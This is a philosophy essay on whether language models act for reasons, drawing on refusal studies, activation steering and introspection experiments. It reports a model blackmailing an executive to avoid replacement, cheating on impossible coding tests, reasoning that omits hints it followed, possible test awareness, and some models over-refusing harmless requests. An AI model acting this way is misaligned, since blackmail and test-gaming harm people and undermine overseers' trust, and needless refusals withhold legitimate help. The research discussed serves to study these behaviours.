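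Another team had asked philosophers to write detailed criteria for analysing moral cases, and found that the best models met about 60 to 70 per cent of them. Lazar's group suspected this comparison was unfair because the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. When the group asked models to write criteria too, their scores rose as high as 89 per cent. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

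Models do less well when their judgements have to fit together. The group wrote sets of seven statements in which each was clearly preferable to the one before, such as a charity receiving £10, then £100, and so on. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The group then asked them to choose between each statement and an unrelated one. A coherent model should choose the charity statement more often as the sum rises. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure of coherence, while a base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 10 per cent. So a model can recognise that one option is better than another without its choices consistently reflecting this.

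The group's study of refusals comes closest to testing whether models act on reasons. The researchers asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody, and included other cases where a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while xAI's Grok was willing to help in both. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished them better. If a model refuses just as often whether or not a rule deserves respect, the rule's legitimacy is probably not its reason for refusing. Lazar attributes the failure to the models' training rather than to an inability to tell the difference. If he is right, the models can recognise the reason but don't act on it, which is a failure of what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity.

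### Whether passing is enough

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, asks whether a robot can act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. This requires more than an explanation of the robot's behaviour. Someone who misses a lecture because he overslept doesn't act on the consideration that he had overslept, but he does act on the consideration that he keeps oversleeping if he sees a doctor about it. A robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour in the way that oversleeping explains the missed lecture. Ward and colleagues' test can show which outcome a system's behaviour depends on, but the thermostat passes it without taking anything to favour heating the room.

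In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning already produces agents, whereas supervised learning, in which a program learns to match given answers, does not. A program trained by reinforcement learning learns to do things now because of what they make possible later, as when a chess program gives up a pawn to win a queen. Language models are hard to classify this way because developers first train them to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning as well.

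In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung discusses another of Butlin's arguments, about programs that choose between actions by representing what each would lead to and how valuable that would be. Butlin says that because these programs choose in this way, they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and he concludes that they act for reasons. A similar argument could be made about the rats that passed both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions.

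Dung replies that this shows only that the programs are goal-directed. If goal-directedness were enough for acting for a reason, the calculations by which a person's brain guides her hand might also count, though she can neither reflect on nor experience them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise, and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung intends these conditions to be sufficient, and leaves open whether a system could make reasons its own in other ways. This is sensible, since strictly requiring reflection would exclude infants.

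Dung compares agents on five dimensions: acting for reasons, goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help) and planning. A language model that only answers questions scores low on autonomy and efficacy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it and can only produce text. Coding agents, which run programs and change files, score higher on efficacy, but that doesn't make them better at reflecting on their reasons.

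In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models act for reasons. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that picking this way isn't choosing, because nothing in the process evaluates the alternatives or commits to one. The argument also covers models that write out their reasoning first, since they produce the reasoning in the same way.

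Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but a model's output needn't be random. An engineer can set the model to pick the most probable word every time, which leaves open whether reasons shaped the probabilities. Keshet also contrasts control by reasons with control by statistical correlations, but a system could have both. We could describe a rat's brain entirely in terms of cells firing, and it would still be true that the rat stopped pressing because the pellets had become disgusting.

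Keshet's more important premise is that a language model's states have meaning only because people interpret them, just as a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way. By contrast, someone who thinks that there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her. Keshet also holds that a model does not own what it produces. It may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. The group's results on coherence give this last point some support, though they also suggest that models are becoming more consistent.

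In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton agree that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and feeling, but they don't conclude that AI systems can't be agents. They treat agency as a cluster of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, planning and learning from mistakes. By this standard, even a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a little agency. They compare AI agents with companies, which can pursue goals, break rules and pay fines without having a unified mind. The comparison supports holding AI agents accountable better than it supports saying that they act for reasons of their own. When a company closes a factory to save money, its directors understand that reason, but an AI agent isn't made up of people who could understand a reason in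 this way.

These writers disagree about what makes a consideration the system's own reason. For Butlin, it is enough that the system represents the consideration and uses it to pursue its goals. Chai and Railton likewise identify agency by what a system's capacities enable it to do. Dung also requires reflection, which is another thing a system might be able to do. Keshet holds that no pattern of behaviour is enough unless the system's states mean something to the system itself. Anyone who thinks that the woman with the glass had a reason but that a program could not have one might say that the program's states lack this meaning.

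Keshet denies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would give a system meaning of its own, so no test of behaviour could refute this view. Keshet allows that such meaning may have a physical basis but doesn't say what that basis is, so it is hard to check whether a model lacks it. Consciousness is one candidate, but Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could respond to moral reasons, and act for them, without being conscious.

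### Reasons and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, most philosophers think this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but several have recently suggested that some form of agency might be enough. Dung uses the five dimensions to make this suggestion more precise, without endorsing it. A system needs goals to have interests based on agency, but having goals isn't enough, because even bacteria have them in a minimal sense. A system that plans far ahead has more to lose by being destroyed, since its long-term goals would go unmet.

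The capacity to act for reasons is relevant to moral status because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them comes to care about them, and its interests might then matter morally. This argument depends on Dung's demanding conception of acting for reasons. If Butlin's conception is correct, a game-playing program could act for reasons without caring about anything, and it would be odd to infer that we can wrong it by switching it off. A being that fails Dung's test could still have moral status, since a baby who can't reflect on her reasons can still suffer.

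Lazar connects normative competence with personhood, the status of having rights against others. Shrimp might have interests we should consider, but they aren't persons. Lazar thinks nearly any plausible theory makes some normative competence necessary for personhood. If that competence and the ability to work out what one wants from life were together sufficient for personhood, developers of normatively competent systems would have to decide whether to give them that ability too, and whether withholding it was permissible.

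### An assistant with no thirst and no plan

Suppose someone asks an assistant built on a language model to book a train to the airport for a noon flight. The assistant books the 7.40 rather than the cheaper 9.15, which would arrive too late. For an evening flight, it would have booked the 9.15. It passes Ward and colleagues' test because it gives up the early train when the later one would also get the traveller there in time. The assistant wasn't moved by thirst or fear, and it had no plan before the request. Neither fact rules out that it had a reason, since Searle got up and paced without a plan, and a cook can want a better stew without being hungry.

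Korsgaard would require the assistant to recognise the time of the flight as a reason and to book the train because it recognised this. The assistant can write that the 9.15 would arrive too late. On Schlosser's weaker version, being disposed to offer this justification is enough if the disposition helped to cause the booking, but what the assistant writes doesn't show whether the disposition had this effect.

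For Davidson, the assistant needs some favourable attitude toward getting the traveller to the airport, but this needn't be a bodily drive, since even moral views and passing fancies count. The assistant plausibly has such an attitude if a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. Smithies and Weiss would ask whether anything about catching the flight attracts the assistant. If nothing does, they could compare it to the man who turns on radios.

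The assistant can also answer Anscombe's question "Why?" It can say that it is booking the 7.40 to get the traveller to the airport so that she can catch her flight. But Anscombe requires the agent to know this without observing what it does. The assistant may have worked out its answer by rereading the conversation, as the split-brain patient P.S. explained why he had chosen the shovel after seeing his hand point to it.

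The assistant most plausibly acts for a reason on the view that responding to reasons is enough, especially if it also takes account of a strike on the line or a traveller who can't manage stairs. Arpaly would also want it to show concern, which affects what an agent notices. Someone who cared about the traveller's trip, for example, might mention without being asked that her passport was about to expire.

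Carruthers could say that training simply produced the booking, as practice produces a tennis player's backhand, and that the assistant selected nothing in the light of beliefs and desires. A fixed habit of booking early trains to airports wouldn't have changed for an evening flight, but the assistant may have learned from many similar requests to respond one way to noon flights and another to evening ones. To test this, we could give it a problem it is unlikely to have met before, such as an airport whose station closes on odd-numbered days. If it then booked a coach for the 13th and a train for the 14th, it would be harder to believe that it was only repeating a routine.

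## What altering a language model's internal states shows about its reasons

Researchers can test an assistant's explanation of why it booked a particular train by changing the activity inside the language model while it works, then observing what it does and how it explains itself. Surgeons did something similar when they stimulated patients' brains, but they couldn't target a motive such as desperation or repeat the same test hundreds of times.

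### How activation steering works

A language model handles text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. The model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. A researcher can find the pattern that goes with bread by recording this list when someone asks the model about bread, recording it again for many other topics, and subtracting the average of the other lists from the first. She can then add the pattern to the model's activity while it does something else. Multiplying the pattern by a larger number makes the effect stronger.

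Activation steering alters a language model's internal states. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), researchers have used it to change models' refusals, personalities and factual accuracy, though it is unclear exactly why such a simple method works.

Steering a model gives better evidence about causes than observing it. An internal pattern that is stronger when the model cheats might be a result of the cheating, but if adding the pattern makes the model cheat more often, the pattern helps to cause the cheating.

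### Blackmail and impossible tests

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity that matched 171 emotion words. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed whatever was also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

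The resulting patterns respond to a text's meaning as well as its words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by having the model play Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a modest amount of the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72 per cent. Subtracting the same amount, or adding "calm" instead, reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that this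 was an early, unreleased version of the model and that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. This may be partly because the released version is better at recognising the scenario as a test.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" pattern to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so a simple formula would give their sums. The model cheated on this task in 30 per cent of trials without steering, and in every trial with some of the "desperate" pattern added. In one of the steered trials, it wrote code that checked only ten numbers before applying the formula to the whole list.

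In that case, the model's written reasoning was calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" also led to cheating but left visible traces, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

### Whether desperation works like a drive

In some ways, the "desperate" pattern works like a drive. Adding it had different effects in different settings, leading the model to threaten Kyle in one and to write dishonest code in another. In an unsteered attempt at the list task, the pattern also grew stronger each time the model failed and weakened once the cheat had passed the tests, much as thirst builds and then fades with drinking.

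But the patterns are mostly local: they reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude tells a story about a frightened child, the pattern for fear tracks the child's fear. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on other dialogues of the same kind, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content. They concluded that if the model has anything like a persistent mood, their methods missed it.

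The model may not need one. It can draw on earlier parts of a conversation at every step, so a failed test could produce the pattern again whenever the test became relevant. The woman might also forget her thirst during a gripping story, but her body would still be short of water, which would make her thirsty again. The model has only the conversation to renew its desperation. The pattern therefore resembles a drive in how it affects behaviour at a given moment, but there is no evidence of a lasting need behind it.

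Even if desperation is a drive, it may not be the model's reason. In one steered trial, the model wrote that threatening Kyle was "my only chance to survive". If this was its reason, desperation explains why the model acted on it when it usually doesn't, as fear may explain why Robert put off seeing his doctor. On Davidson's view, the model threatened Kyle for this reason if it had a favourable attitude toward surviving and believed that a threat would help, and these caused the threat in the right way. The steering shows that desperation was a cause of the threat, but not that it worked through the belief. Large amounts of "angry" made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret to threaten Kyle. If the model had a reason for doing that, it was closer to revenge than to survival.

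We could learn more by steering the model toward desperation again in a scenario where Kyle is having an affair but has no say over the replacement. If the model still threatened him, it would resemble the stimulated rats that gnawed wood when their food was gone. If it instead wrote to whoever was in charge, the pattern would seem to have made it respond more strongly to a consideration, as the responsiveness view requires.

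The programming case poses less difficulty for Anscombe's test than it first appears. If someone asked the model why it was checking for equal steps, it could answer that it wanted to pass the tests. That would be a good answer even without mentioning the desperation, just as a student who copies an essay the night before a deadline can truthfully say that he wanted to pass. The model would have to deny that pressure had influenced it to be in the same position as the shoppers who chose stockings.

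### Whether written reasoning states what moved the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a chemistry question comes with a note that a professor favours answer C. The model chooses C and gives a chemical argument that doesn't mention the professor. If it chooses B without the note, the note influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

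These omissions resemble what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Here too, the stated reason may be incomplete but not false, because the model may have relied on both the chemical argument and the professor.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026) gives stronger grounds for suspicion. It studied two small models that had to decide whether to use a software tool, and found a signal related to this decision in the models' activity before they had written any reasoning. Steering this signal could reverse the decision and change the reasoning. In one example, a model correctly did nothing because it had no tool for playing media. After steering, it used the volume control as if it were a play button. Steering with an unrelated pattern reversed no decisions.

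Here the written reasoning seems partly to justify something the model was already inclined to do. But steering didn't change the model's behaviour in some examples, so the early signal doesn't fully determine what the model does. A man who is inclined to take a cab before he compares the fares may likewise change his mind when he sees the price.

Whether a model's written reasoning matters seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, and that models sometimes go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested whether reasoning matters by putting errors into it and checking whether they affected what followed. It argues that the difficulty of the task shapes how much the reasoning contributes. This makes sense, because a model can use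 the figures it has written down during a long calculation but gains nothing from explaining the capital of France if it already knows it.

We can't use correct answers as a sign of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the model tended to be uncertain about its unfaithful answers, but found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether the answers were right. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words as it writes each part of its reasoning, and use the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

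Altered models can also make up explanations for other people's behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that small open models defended an implanted belief about what they had been asked, sometimes by supposing the user had made a mistake.

The test closest to the responsiveness view comes from *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. Researchers change the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the assistant writes that it chose the 7.40 train because of the noon flight, but books the same train when the flight is in the evening, the flight time wasn't its reason, or at least not its only one.

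Researchers could also use this test to train models. A model might learn to pass it by describing its decisions more accurately or by making decisions that fit its descriptions. In the second case, its stated reasons would guide its decisions, much as the list guides what Anscombe's shopper buys.

### A word the model didn't choose

If a model explains itself only by rereading the conversation, it is like P.S., who explained his choice of the shovel after seeing where his hand was pointing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can also detect their own internal states. Of the several Claude models he studied, the most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best.

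In one experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically replied that it was an accident.

He then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern for bread to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. This time the model often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one example it confidently gave a plausible explanation, and in another it began an explanation but withdrew it as too odd.

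Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and several controls. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, so the effect didn't come just from altering the model's activity. Adding the right pattern after the word had appeared didn't have the effect either. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, which made it less likely that the pattern had just made the model misread that sentence.

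The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model can't have relied only on rereading it. Its answer also depended on its earlier internal activity. This is closer to what Anscombe wants than an answer based on the text, but the model may still be finding out what it intended from evidence. A shopper who discovers margarine in her basket might do the same by checking her list to see whether she meant to buy it. If someone has secretly added margarine to the list, she will decide that she did. Someone with practical knowledge knows what she is doing without needing such evidence.

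On Davidson's view, the model didn't say "bread" for a reason, whatever it claimed afterwards, because Lindsey put the word in its response and the pattern he added did not help produce it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted longer passages that argued against a model's settled preferences. If a model consistently preferred independent games to blockbusters, for example, they made it appear to have praised blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9 and 35 per cent of these passages, depending on where they came in the conversation, and it never disowned text it had written itself. It often went back to its usual preference while still accepting the inserted text as its own. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned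 to their usual one. A model can therefore respond to a conflict with its preferences without being able to report that someone else wrote the words, which fits the responsiveness view better than Anscombe's.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar separation. Models trained as assistants were more certain of what to write next when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. But when asked whether text had been inserted, they used a different mechanism, which became active only just before they had to answer. This looks more like working out the answer once asked, whereas the first kind of recognition is present while the model works.

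### Noticing an injected thought

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best choice of layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

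The model usually failed to detect the injected concept. In one trial, where the concept was "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the reply even though the model reported no injected thought, much as models can follow hints without mentioning them.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the successes show. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injections made a small Llama model more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. This fully accounted for its apparent success at detecting the injections. But a tendency to say yes can't explain how the same model could identify which of ten sentences an injection had affected with up to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

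In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Both could often detect an injection but not identify the concept. When one of them, Qwen, named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice that something has affected them and then supply a plausible guess. Qwen's reports of detecting an injection also need some caution, because under one strong injection it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time.

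In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they used the prompt to push a model toward a concept, without altering its internal activity. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detected something unusual but didn't recognise it as a change to their own internal states. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may do better.

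Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), advised by Lindsey, found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the ability to notice injected concepts is sturdier than its low success rate suggests. In Gemma, an open model, parts of the network that respond to an injection suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This mechanism is absent before the model is trained as an assistant, and it is largely separate from the one that names the concept. When the researchers removed the pattern that makes the model refuse requests, the model noticed 64 per cent of injections instead of 11 per cent, though its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7 per cent.

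Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into a Qwen model during one exchange and removed it before asking about it in the next. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent. When the prompt explained how the model might have access to its earlier activity, this rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent when nothing had been injected. Signs of the injection were visible inside the model even when it answered no. But the same explanation made a larger Llama model less accurate, so a model's reports about itself depend heavily on how the question is worded.

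One can notice an influence without identifying it correctly, and this matters a great deal for Anscombe's question. Someone who can tell that something has influenced her, but guesses wrongly what it was, can't give her reason. The experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but not that the model can usually say which consideration it acted on.

### Models and stimulated patients

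The model that claimed "bread" as its own resembles Delgado's patient, who said he was looking for his slippers when the current turned his head. But the current moved the patient, whereas Lindsey's injection changed only whether the model accepted a word that Lindsey had typed. A closer comparison would be a patient whose arm a surgeon lifts while an electrode makes her believe that she raised it. We would learn from her case how people come to claim movements as their own, but very little about whether they move for reasons.

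The emotion study is closer to the experiments in which electrical current produced an urge, because the steering did change what the model did. It is less clear whose urge it was. When a patient feels a need to move her leg, the need is hers. The "desperate" pattern comes from stories about characters, and it is also active when the model reads a desperate email from someone else. If a surgeon could strengthen a novelist's idea of thirst while she was writing, her characters might drink more even though she wasn't thirsty. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that the model works by playing a character, so whatever drives the character also drives the model's behaviour. They are right about what causes the behaviour. When Alex sends a threatening email, the model has sent it, whether we describe the desperation as Alex's or the model's.

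We also rely on patients to tell us what they felt. Fried's team knew that a woman felt a need to do something with her right hand only because she told them. A model's report of an urge is much weaker evidence, because models often miss an injected concept or name the wrong one. But researchers can measure and alter a model's activity far more precisely than a surgeon can alter a patient's. The Stanford Luo Lab's page *how emotions affect llms* calls it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

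The woman whom an electrode made thirsty could relieve her thirst by drinking. The "desperate" pattern weakened when the model passed the tests by cheating, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model felt relief. If the model felt nothing, it had no discomfort to escape, and its reason for cheating, if it had one, was to pass the tests.
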